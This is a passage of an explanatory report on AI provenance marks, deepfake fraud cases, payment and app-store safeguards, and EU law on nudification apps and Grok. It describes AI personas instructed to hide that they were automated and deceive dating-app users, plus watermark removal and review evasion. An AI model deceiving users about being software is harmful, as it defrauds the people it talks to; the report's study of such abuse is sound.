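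Audio watermarks are the least documented. Google places its watermark in the sound's frequencies, and the website can show which parts of a recording contain it. But OpenAI warns that a clip may be too short or too heavily altered for its checker to find the watermark. Gowal and colleagues' results for images can't show how well audio watermarks survive alteration, because a phone line damages a recording in different ways than a photo app damages an image.

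### A signed history of the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signed origin records. Records that follow the standard are often labeled "Content Credentials" for users. They can describe genuine photographs as well as generated pictures.

When someone takes a photograph with a phone that supports the standard, the phone calculates a hash, a short string derived from the image data that changes if even one pixel changes. It then writes a record containing the hash and details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a private key stored on the phone. Other people can check the signature with a matching public key but can't use that key to create a new signature. A certificate links the public key to the phone's manufacturer.

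If a newspaper crops the picture, the original hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports C2PA keeps the earlier record and adds a second, separately signed record that describes the crop and contains a new hash. When a reader opens the picture, her software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures, and compares the certificates with a list of trusted signers. She can then see that a particular camera took the picture and a particular program cropped it.

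Generated images work the same way, except that the first record names the generator. A sample result in OpenAI's documentation shows a C2PA record with OpenAI as the issuer, the time of creation and a "trusted" status, but the SynthID check on the same image detects no watermark. Either signal can therefore identify a file when the other fails. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for using both, noting that the record holds more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

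A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the scene was real. A phone can sign a photograph of a staged event, or of a screen showing a generated picture. A genuine, signed picture of one fire can also appear under a caption about another, although the date in the record may show that the caption is wrong. OpenAI warns that its checker doesn't confirm that content is accurate or in the right context, and doesn't identify who made it or why.

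A missing origin record proves very little, because for now nearly all genuine photographs lack one. In July 2026, Rescorla reported that iPhones didn't add C2PA records and that, of Google's phones, only the Pixel 10 did. Web browsers didn't display the records. Google plans to add them to video from several Pixel models.

### What labels do to readers

A record or watermark helps ordinary readers only if somebody tells them about it, usually with a label. Experiments suggest that labels also affect how readers respond to content that isn't false.

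*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

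A label can reduce readers' trust in a journalist who discloses that AI tidied up a true headline, while a competitor who doesn't disclose the same use keeps that trust. But a label may not make an argument less persuasive, as Gallegos and colleagues found with political messages. Readers can reasonably doubt a reported fact because of its source and still accept an argument they can judge for themselves.

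Labels can also make readers trust unlabeled content more. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people a mix of headlines, some with warnings from fact-checkers. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them, but people who saw warnings on some headlines rated the unmarked false ones as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. A second study with 1,568 people found the same pattern in which headlines people would consider sharing. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

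Those warnings were about truth, not AI, so this is indirect evidence about AI labels, but the same reasoning applies. If people believe a platform labels generated pictures, they will think an unlabelled picture is more likely to be a photograph. The more generated pictures the platform catches, the stronger that inference should be.

### How often platforms show the marks

In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator found labels on 169 of 516 posts across the same platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved by March.

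Much of the failure comes from companies using different marks. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Meta's image tool marked its images as AI-generated in a field of ordinary photo metadata. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of those images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Indicator found that Meta's tool didn't appear to add C2PA records at all, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The device used for uploading also affected whether a label appeared.

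The audit was also an easy test, because the pictures came from well-known companies that had promised to cooperate and the person posting them wanted to see the labels. Someone trying to deceive people would choose a tool that adds no mark.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-generated, and 20 of those are deliberate deceptions made with tools that leave no mark. A platform labels 120 of the other 180. Of the 880 posts without a label, 80 are generated, or 9%, down from 20% of all posts. Readers are therefore right to consider an unlabelled post less likely to be generated. But none of the deceptions are labelled, so they make up 2.3% of the unlabelled posts, compared with 2% of all posts. Labelling more of the honest generated posts would raise that share further.

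### Lost, removed and forged marks

| Problem | Watermark | Signed origin record | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposting | Usually survives in images, less reliably in edited text | Easily lost through screenshots, resizing or format changes | May disappear when someone copies the file to another platform |
| Deliberate removal | Possible, but takes more effort | Easy | Easy for anyone who can crop or repost the file |
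| Open-weight generators | The user can leave out the marking step | The user can leave out the record | The platform has no mark to read |
| False attribution | A forger may add a mark to genuine material | A stolen key can sign a fake | A user or platform can label a real photograph as generated |

Rescorla reports that techniques for removing SynthID and similar watermarks already exist, and cites theoretical work suggesting that some watermarks may be impossible to protect completely. Gowal and colleagues also say that perfect security is impossible, and that they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Such watermarks may still be useful against careless users, who make up a large part of the problem, but they are much less useful against a state-backed operation with a technical staff.

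A public checker lets a forger find out whether an attempt to remove a watermark has worked. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries per user. Google sets daily limits on its website and bans bulk checking by software, which probably helps but also prevents newsrooms from using the site to screen thousands of pictures. OpenAI offers automated checks for its own images and audio. For text, where small edits do more damage, it is giving researchers access to the detector first.

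Open-weight generators are a more basic limit because a person can avoid the mark without any attack, by running the model on a private computer with software that doesn't add one. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult. Rescorla thinks that pictures from a model slightly behind the best ones will often be convincing enough. A law that requires hosted services to mark their output can't ensure that files generated at home are marked.

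False attribution is in some ways worse than a missing mark, because people have been told to trust the mark. If a forger adds a watermark to genuine footage of a crime, the checker's result will seem to confirm the suspect's claim that AI made it. A milder form of the problem can occur without a forger. Google's "watermark detected" result covers material that AI has edited as well as generated, so a real photograph may carry the mark because someone used AI to remove a lamp post. A politician could then cite the result as proof that the whole picture is fake.

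Forged signatures have the opposite effect, making a fake look genuine. Every camera that signs its pictures must contain a key, and Rescorla expects determined attackers to extract keys from at least some devices. A manufacturer can make viewers' software reject a stolen key, but honest pictures signed with the same key may also become suspect.

### Marking fakes or proving what is genuine

Marking generated material depends on cooperation from the people who make it, including those who want to deceive. Signing genuine material depends on people who want to be believed, so they have a reason to protect the signature. A fake becomes more convincing if it loses its watermark, while a genuine photograph that loses its signature is then only as doubtful as most other photographs.

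For these reasons, Rescorla considers signed provenance for authentic content the most practical approach to AI-generated disinformation, despite its problems. A government or newspaper can sign what it publishes instead of relying on a camera's signature, which avoids having to preserve a record through every edit. The main obstacle is that publishers have little reason to sign material until readers' software displays signatures, and software companies have little reason to add that feature while so few files are signed. Rescorla suggests that governments could begin by signing their own material.

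Signed origin records would help most against impersonation of official sources. If Peru's education authority had signed its messages and schools had known to check, the Russian operators would have found it much harder to pose as the authority. The Florida newspaper did publish the column by Ervin B. Hoskins, the invented journalist, so its signature would have shown readers which newspaper to hold responsible, but not whether the author existed.

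Signatures also work poorly for leaks. The same Russian operation produced fake leaked documents, and nobody expects a leaked document to carry its owner's signature. A genuine whistleblower may have good reason to remove any record that could identify her. Her evidence would then be as easy to dismiss as the bystander's unsigned video.

Watermarks are still worth having, mainly because they require no effort from the user. Many people who pass off generated material as genuine use a popular service and don't think about marks. The donor who sent the archive an old man's invented memories might well have been one of them. Checking the recording for a watermark could have exposed it, while signatures on genuine recordings from 2026 would not have helped anyone judge one that supposedly came from decades earlier.

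Neither watermarks nor signed origin records help much when an accounts clerk hears what sounds like her employer's voice on the phone. She has no file to upload to a detector during the call, and genuine calls aren't signed either, so a missing signature doesn't show that the call is fake. To find out whether the request is real, she has to check it through another channel.

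## Checks outside the AI system: two frauds traced step by step

In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup faced a problem much like the accounts clerk's when people who looked and sounded like senior colleagues asked for confidential payments. The employee sent the impostors about $25 million. In April 2026 a studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four of the supposed people were AI personas. Neither fraud depended on a flaw in an AI model. Colleagues, banks, app stores and payment companies all had chances to interrupt them without controlling the models.

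### How Arup lost the money

The employee worked in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office. Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* dates the first message to mid-January. The message appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and concerned a secret transaction. According to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024, the impostors then invited the employee to a prerecorded group video call, ended it on a pretext, and sent further instructions by instant message. Police believe they made the recording from public footage of the executive.

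| Stage | What happened | Check that could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | A message announces a secret transaction | A call to the finance chief on a number from the company directory |
| Group video call | Recorded likenesses of colleagues give instructions, and the call ends in a hurry | A question that needs an answer |
| After the call | Instructions continue by message | The same call to the finance chief |
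| Within a week | The employee makes 15 transfers, worth HK$200 million, to five local accounts | A second approver, a hold on payments to new accounts, the banks' checks on account holders |
| By 29 January | The employee speaks to head office, discovers the fraud and tells the police | An earlier report, while the banks could still freeze the money |

Reports differ slightly on who else was involved. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reports that police said the clerk was the only real person on the call. The Standard reports that other employees were also told to attend, and that the impostors contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. Both accounts can be true if the other employees never joined.

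Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). He said the criminals had not compromised any of the company's systems, so Arup had nothing to patch.

### Calling back on a known number

Almost any question would have exposed the Arup recording, because nobody was there to answer it. But a Hong Kong police inspector told The Standard that employees seldom interrupt a boss, and that scammers leave quickly to avoid questions about details. Hong Kong police also advise people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head, and to watch for distortions when they do. This check is becoming less reliable, since Rescorla reports that software can now produce convincing live deepfakes of a particular person from limited samples.

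A call-back exposes the fraud however good the imitation is. The employee ends the conversation, looks up the finance chief's number in the company's own records and calls it. The real finance chief will say that he knows nothing about a secret transaction.

The number has to come from a source the impostors don't control. In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged $129 million fraud in which impostors also posed as the people who could confirm their story. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the false chief executive would tell an employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm who were supposedly working on the same deal. Members of the group then played the lawyers. An employee who used the contact details in the message would have thought she had checked the story when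 she had only spoken to a second impostor. The three were in Europe awaiting extradition, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), and no court had tested the charges.

Victims often make the right check, but too late. The Arup employee learned the truth from head office after the fifteenth transfer. In a case reported in October 2026, the chief executive of a Singapore-based firm authorised a $36.3 million transfer after a WhatsApp call from someone posing as its chairman. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) reports that he discovered the fraud only when he later checked on the supposed acquisition. A company can avoid this by requiring a verification call before payment, whether or not anyone is suspicious.

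The call usually delays honest users by a few minutes, but time zones can make the delay much longer. In January, it is two in the morning in London when it is ten in Hong Kong. Arup's finance chief would have needed a deputy who could confirm payments at that hour, or some genuine payments would have had to wait until the afternoon in Hong Kong. A fixed rule does make the call less awkward for junior staff, because they no longer have to imply that they suspect their boss.

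The World Economic Forum (2025) lists call-backs to pre-verified numbers as good practice, along with agreed "safe words" for sensitive conversations. Asking for a safe word is faster than calling back, but an impostor who learns the word becomes more convincing.

Telephone companies can automate part of the check. Rescorla would like wider deployment of STIR/SHAKEN, a system that authenticates the number a call comes from. It would help the accounts clerk if a fraudster faked her employer's number on an ordinary phone line, but it wouldn't have helped at Arup, where the impostors used video calls and messages. Rescorla also suggests technology that identifies callers by name, though few people can use it yet. He doesn't expect a complete solution, because fraudsters use excuses such as a lost phone to persuade people to leave the usual channels.

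### A second approver

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. Suppose an impostor can fool four in ten employees. If two employees judge the request separately, the chance that both approve it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But if the first employee vouches for the deal and the second then approves nine times in ten, the chance is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, close to the 40% chance with one employee. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the second employee checking the request independently, preferably by making the call-back.

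Fraudsters try to prevent this. Woollacott reports that one of the three defendants, a British citizen who allegedly played most of the lawyers, kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call" for persuading victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

A second approval built into the banking software is harder to avoid, because the payment can't go out until somebody else has seen it. A demand for secrecy then conflicts with company procedure, and that conflict gives the employee a reason to stop.

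Even so, the second approver may believe the same story. At Arup, the impostors were apparently ready to approach several employees, so they might have deceived a second approver too.

If a company exempts its most senior people from needing a second approval, its largest payments are the least protected. Ma, in *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts*, describes a two-week police operation that uncovered 69 cases with total losses of about HK$214 million. One senior director, deceived by someone posing as the chief executive, had transferred HK$134 million of that. The $36.3 million in the Singapore case was also transferred on a chief executive's authority.

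Requiring two approvals for every invoice would waste a lot of time, and a small firm may have only one bookkeeper. Requiring the second approval only for payments above a threshold reduces the burden. Arup's transfers averaged about HK$13 million, so even a high threshold would have covered them. A fraudster who knows the threshold can ask for smaller payments, but stealing HK$200 million in payments below HK$1 million would take more than 200 payments, and each would give somebody another chance to notice the fraud.

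### Holding the money back

A security expert quoted by Construction Briefing said that stolen money is probably gone "in seconds" after it reaches the criminals' account. He recommended making doubtful payments harder to complete straight away.

A smaller fraud shows why speed matters. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a finance director who joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of his chief executive. The next day, 26 March 2025, he sent more than $499,000 to a local account, and the criminals moved nearly all of it to Hong Kong. When they asked for another $1.4 million on 27 March, he became suspicious and alerted his bank. Hong Kong police froze the transferred money on 28 March, and Singapore police seized the remaining $5,000 or so.

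That recovery was unusually complete and depended partly on the criminals' greed. In the $36.3 million case, police seized several million dollars, but the thieves had sent money to overseas accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. IBTimes UK reports that full recovery would be difficult.

A company can give itself more time to discover a fraud by holding large payments to new accounts. Suppose the Arup employee had made three equal transfers a day for five days and discovered the fraud at the end of the fifth. A two-day hold would have kept back the six transfers from the last two days, worth HK$80 million, and a one-week hold would have kept back all 15. The hold has to cover every large payment to a new account, not just the first. Otherwise, if all five accounts were new to Arup, ten of the 15 transfers would have gone through without a hold as repeat payments.

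The hold mostly burdens honest suppliers, who wait longer for their first payment, and it could make a purchase with a tight deadline fall through. The burden is much smaller if the hold covers only large payments to new accounts. If 20 of a firm's 1,000 monthly payments meet both conditions, the hold delays 2% of its payments.

Banks can also make it harder for criminals to receive money. The Arup impostors needed five local accounts, and the 71 people arrested in Ma's report allegedly operated "stooge" accounts for scammers. Stricter identity checks would catch some false account holders, but a stooge can open an account with genuine documents and then hand over control. Banks therefore also have to monitor how people use their accounts, which will sometimes lead them to freeze an honest customer's unusual payment.

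### Dating apps with few real people

These checks work badly when the supposed person exists only on an app. A finance employee can find the real finance chief's number, but a man who meets an invented woman on a dating app has no independent number for her. He can ask for a video call, but the studio had prepared for that.

Anthropic found that the studio paid real people to do what its AI personas couldn't, such as appearing on live video and following users back on social media. It mixed their profiles into the same feed, at about one real person to three personas, and users couldn't tell which was which. When no worker was available, the software could play a recorded "video" instead. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

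Claude, Anthropic's model, produced about 2.36 million messages for the personas in two weeks. The apps had at least 25,000 users, so each received an average of up to 94 messages, or nearly seven a day. The apps limited users' matches and messages and sold them coins to continue. The longer a persona kept someone interested, the more coins the studio could sell. Anthropic did not report how much the users spent.

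The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion service, but they also told personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. An honest role-play service might also want its characters to stay in role, but its customers would know they were talking to software. This studio advertised its apps as fully human. Anthropic would have had to look at the apps and their advertising, as well as the conversations, to see the difference.

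### What app stores and payment companies could check

Apple and Google review apps before publishing them, so they could have compared the advertising with the product. The studio designed its apps to pass that review. A hidden controller changed the interface only while reviewers were looking. The developers also gave parts of the code different names in each app so that automated checks wouldn't link the 20 or more versions. A built-in browser could send customers to outside payment processors, and the studio could hide this browser from reviewers by changing a server setting.

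The fraud was misuse, but this way around the review was also a technical flaw, because the correct result is clear: reviewers should see the same app as customers. Stores could get closer to that by retesting released apps from ordinary phones and accounts, and by buying some coins to see where the money goes. Repeated tests would cost the stores money and might delay updates from honest developers, but stores could limit both problems by concentrating on apps that sell contact with other people.

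Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that Apple will require an 18+ rating by 12 January 2027 for dating apps and AI companion services with romantic or sexual interactions, with the rating based on new declarations from developers. This may protect some children, but it would do little for the adults on the studio's apps. Developers who hid a payment page from reviewers could also lie in a declaration.

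Strict store rules can also push a business elsewhere. Rescorla points out that both big app stores restrict pornographic apps, and people mostly get pornography through the web instead. A dating-app studio could also move to the web, but would probably find fewer customers there.

A payment processor might notice a fraud that a store had missed. It could see a merchant selling coins and perhaps unusually many refund requests. It could then ask what the coins were for, delay paying the merchant, or close the account. Losing payment services would affect the income from every persona at once, whereas a studio that loses access to Claude can try another model. But honest dating services also have disappointed customers who want refunds, so a processor that closed accounts too readily could shut down a lawful business that had no other way to take payments.

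### Removing apps, sharing findings and warning victims

Each company saw only part of the operation. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another developer's model suggested replies for the paid workers, and a third model made profile pictures. App store reviewers saw a version of the apps prepared for them. Anthropic therefore sent details to the other AI companies, and told Apple and Google who had published the apps and how the apps had evaded review. It also published app names and internet addresses so that others could look for them.

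When one company shares what it has found, others can run their own checks, but this usually happens after people have lost money. Sharing can also harm bystanders. The studio reached Claude through resellers, and a company that blocked every customer of the same reseller might cut off people who had nothing to do with dating apps. Companies need to share enough evidence for the recipient to make its own decision, without passing on the private conversations of the people who were deceived.

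Platforms can remove an app, advertisement or video once they know about it. Hong Kong police identified 21 deepfake videos of officials and celebrities between November 2023 and May 2024, including 19 reported by the public. Platforms removed all 21, and the police had received no reports of anyone losing money directly because of them. The Hong Kong government presents this as prompt action, but we can't tell from these figures how many losses the removals prevented, since some viewers may not have reported a loss or known which video had misled them.

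Removing one site does not always reduce total activity. Rescorla cites research that found signs that, after the sexual deepfake site Mr. Deepfakes closed, users moved to other sites and total activity did not fall. The studio's many app variants would have made a similar move easy. Removal is more useful if a store can link the variants and act against their publisher. Mistaken removals seriously harm honest developers, who can lose their customers overnight and need a quick way to appeal.

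Authorities can also contact victims while a fraud is still going on. In Operation Level Up, which began in 2024, the FBI warned victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. By April 2026 it had alerted nearly 9,000 of them and helped prevent an estimated $562 million in losses, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crypto scam networks targeting Americans dismantled in global sting, 270+ arrested*. The estimate depends on how much victims would otherwise have sent, which nobody can observe, and the operation was not limited to frauds that used AI.

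A genuine warning places little burden on an honest person. Scammers can also pose as the FBI, so someone who receives such a warning should call the FBI back on a published number.

### Which safeguards act on which risk

In the table below, "acts" means that a safeguard can block a step that most harm of that kind depends on. "In part" means that it covers only some cases or limits the damage afterwards. The ratings are judgements about how each safeguard works, not success rates. Several payment checks are rated "in part" for technical flaws because a thief who breaks into a company's systems may still have to get a payment approved.

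| Safeguard | Technical flaw | Misuse | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code | Acts | In part: closes some jailbreaks, but much misuse needs none | Irrelevant |
| Refusals and classifiers | In part: can block help with an attack, but the flaw remains | Acts, if the request looks harmful | In part: can stop imitation of a real person, but not a false claim added later |
| Account monitoring and bans | In part: can cut off an attacker, but the flaw remains | Acts, until the user finds another account or model | In part: can interrupt a false front, but not withdraw what it has published |
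| Watermarks and detection software | Irrelevant | In part: help platforms find abusive material after someone has made it | In part: can reveal AI output, but miss many fakes |
| Signed origin records | Irrelevant | In part: make it harder to forge official messages | Acts, if the genuine source signs and recipients check |
| Call-back on a known number | In part: can expose a false request from a hacked email account | In part: stops impersonation fraud, but not data theft | Acts on false claims to be a real person, but an invented person has no known number |
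| Second approver | In part: a thief who controls one employee's account needs another approval | In part: protects payments only | In part: the second person may believe the same claim |
| Delayed payment | In part: allows time to stop a theft that began with a break-in | In part: limits financial loss only | In part: allows time to check a claim, but someone still has to check it |
| App-store review | In part: may find faulty code | In part: covers only apps in the store, and developers can deceive reviewers | In part: can compare an app with its advertising |
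| Checks by banks and payment processors | In part: may block stolen money, but the flaw remains | In part: can cut off criminal income, but not harm with other motives | In part: refund requests may expose a false product |
| Platform removal | Irrelevant | In part: limits reach, but the activity may move | In part: removes the material, but some people may already believe it |
| Sharing findings between companies | In part: tells others what to repair | In part: helps others find the same operator, who may return under a new name | In part: exposes known false fronts, but not new ones |

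## What the law asks of developers, deployers and users

A caller who clones an employer's voice to steal money has committed fraud, regardless of who built the cloning service. It is harder to decide whether the company that sold the service should also be responsible for the theft. If only the user is responsible, the company loses nothing by leaving out a consent check. Holding the company responsible too means someone has to decide which harmful uses of a working product its maker should have prevented.

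European product law required makers to address some kinds of misuse before generative AI existed. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that goes against the instructions but that a maker can readily predict, such as a carpenter taking the guard off a circular saw to work faster. The maker has to design the danger out where possible, then add protection, such as a switch that stops the blade when the guard is off. Warnings in the manual are only for the risk that remains.

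A carpenter who is careless with a saw risks his own fingers, whereas a swindler means to hurt someone else. Courts have usually been reluctant to blame a maker for a customer's crime, and a knife company isn't liable for a stabbing. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether a company should be liable for a crime it can predict and could cheaply make harder.

### Two definitions in the EU's AI Act

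The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes the ideas of intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse from product safety. As the annotated text *Prohibited AI Practices* shows, Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, judged from the provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertising. Because advertising counts, a company can't sell an app for undressing women and then rely on a line in its terms about artistic use. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This legal term is broader than deliberate misuse because it includes use by people who mean no harm.

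Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses a system professionally, such as a bank that answers customers with a chatbot. Someone who uses AI only for personal purposes is neither, and Article 2(10), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts them from deployers' duties.

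Providers of "high-risk" systems must assess and reduce the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For example, a company that sells software for ranking office job applicants can predict that a hurried manager will also use it for warehouse jobs, or reject people without reading their applications. The company therefore has to assess the risks of such misuse, change the design to reduce them where it can, and warn buyers about those that remain.

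The European Union's duties for high-risk AI have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Most chatbots, image generators and voice-cloning services aren't on the high-risk list, so these duties won't cover them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to deal with large-scale risks. Hoffmann notes that a voluntary EU code calls for them to map the ways such a risk could lead to harm.

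Under the AI Act, foreseeable misuse had little legal force for ordinary generative tools until 2 December 2026, when the EU applied the concept to sexual images of real people.

### Apps built to undress people

Hoffmann classes undressing apps as harm by design and suggests prohibiting systems whose intended harm is unacceptable. The July regulation prohibits these apps and also covers some general-purpose tools. The ban concerns AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

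A provider breaks the ban on nonconsensual images if its system is intended to make them. It also breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, users can get them without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

| System | Does the provider break the ban on nonconsensual images? |
|---|---|
| An undressing site with no reliable check of consent | Yes, because the images are its intended purpose |
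| A general image tool that readily makes them and has weak safeguards | Yes, because the misuse is foreseeable and the provider has not done enough to prevent it |
| A general image tool with adequate safeguards that one user gets around | Probably not, if the provider takes reasonable steps to correct misuse it learns about |
| An open-weight model that makes them only after substantial alteration | Probably not, because users need a significant technical modification |

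The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The text sets no numerical threshold for a sufficient reduction. If a million people each tried once to make such an image, a filter that stopped 99% of attempts would still let 10,000 through.

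Under the adopted text, a developer with adequate safeguards is not in breach just because one user manages to create a nonconsensual nude with its system. Some reports made the rule sound stricter. Euronews (2026) described the provisional deal in May as making developers of large models directly responsible if people use their systems to create such images. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on its negotiating position, had already proposed an exception for systems with effective safety measures.

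The ban on use has a larger gap because it applies only to deployers, which leaves out a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo. Such cases are left to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise the publication of such deepfakes where serious harm is likely.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, from the European Commission, reports that the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta on the first day what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Company filings mostly leave out harm to third parties. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that such harm becomes a financial risk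 when authorities hold companies to account, so enforcement might also lead companies to disclose it.

On the same day, nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still available in Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent. When ten sites were given a test photo of a person who didn't exist, none rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

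The test picture showed no real person, so undressing it violated nobody's consent, and one morning is too short to judge enforcement. The tick boxes are still a poor sign, because they warn users without preventing misuse. The preamble calls for reliable collection and demonstration of the depicted person's consent, but the tick comes from whoever uploads the photo.

At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The same image can therefore involve both harm by design and misuse. The site's operator built a harmful app and, if Alibaba meant its model for ordinary image editing, also misused the model. As written, the ban can easily cover the operator, but whether it covers Alibaba depends on how readily the unmodified model makes such images. California's AB 621 reaches further along the supply chain. Since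 January 2026, it has let people sue companies that knowingly help deepfake pornography services operate, which could include a web host that ignores evidence that it hosts one.

### What happened with Grok

Grok is a general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available within his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter a photo of a real person by typing a few words, and many used it to sexualise women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of Grok's images, so it is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

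X's first response put the responsibility on users. Its Safety account announced that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, X limited Grok's image features on the network to paying subscribers. This probably made abusers easier to trace, but it didn't change what the tool could do. The following week, X announced that it had stopped Grok on the network from editing images of real people to show them in bikinis and other revealing clothes, including for subscribers.

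That restriction is in one way broader than the new EU ban, which doesn't cover partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. Many of the January pictures of adults put women in bikinis or underwear, so some might have been lawful under the ban even though the women had plainly not agreed to them.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the service. Hosting an image is a separate failure from generating one, so this finding doesn't by itself prove that the January restriction had stopped working.

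Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X the same month and was still publishing updates on it in October. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In September, it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

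The European Commission had still not decided its own case in early December. The ban doesn't apply to what happened in January, so the Commission is relying on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. In her view, X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. That seems right, since people could use Grok without leaving X. Including such tools also matters for future cases, because the July regulation makes these risk reports the starting point for supervising AI inside large platforms.

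A lawsuit in the United States alleges that xAI failed to install "industry-standard guardrails". French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. No court has established either claim.

### Design choices and user responsibility

The Grok case is hard to classify as either harm by design or misuse. X's rules prohibited illegal content, which suggests misuse, but xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator. A developer that promotes sexual content and builds weak barriers around it has good reason to expect that users will make sexual pictures of a particular schoolgirl, even if it doesn't want them to.

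Critics object that calling this "misuse" shifts the blame from the developer to the user. Vergnolle argues that the company chose to remove Grok's guardrails or not to build them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. Team size is weak evidence on its own, because filters do most of the blocking once someone has built them. The ease of making the pictures is stronger evidence. Users didn't have to disguise their requests or get past a barrier that most image generators would have had.

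There is also a practical case for holding developers responsible, because one company can change its product much faster than the police can find thousands of users. Suppose 100,000 people ask a tool for an illegal picture. If the police catch 1% of them afterwards and nobody else is deterred, all 100,000 pictures are still made. If the developer installs a filter that stops 95% of the requests, 5,000 are made. Prosecutions would deter some people, so the real difference may be smaller.

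The opposing argument is that liability for every harmful use would shut down useful tools. Suppose an image service earns one cent per picture, one picture in 100,000 is unlawful, and each unlawful picture leads to $10,000 in damages. The expected damages are ten cents per picture, ten times what the service earns. It would have to close or refuse to make anything that resembled a real person, including medical illustrations and images for virtual fitting rooms. A filter that stopped 95% of the unlawful pictures would reduce the expected damages to half a cent per picture, which the service could afford. A writing service could not use a filter to cut its liability for phishing emails in this way, because they look like honest business mail.

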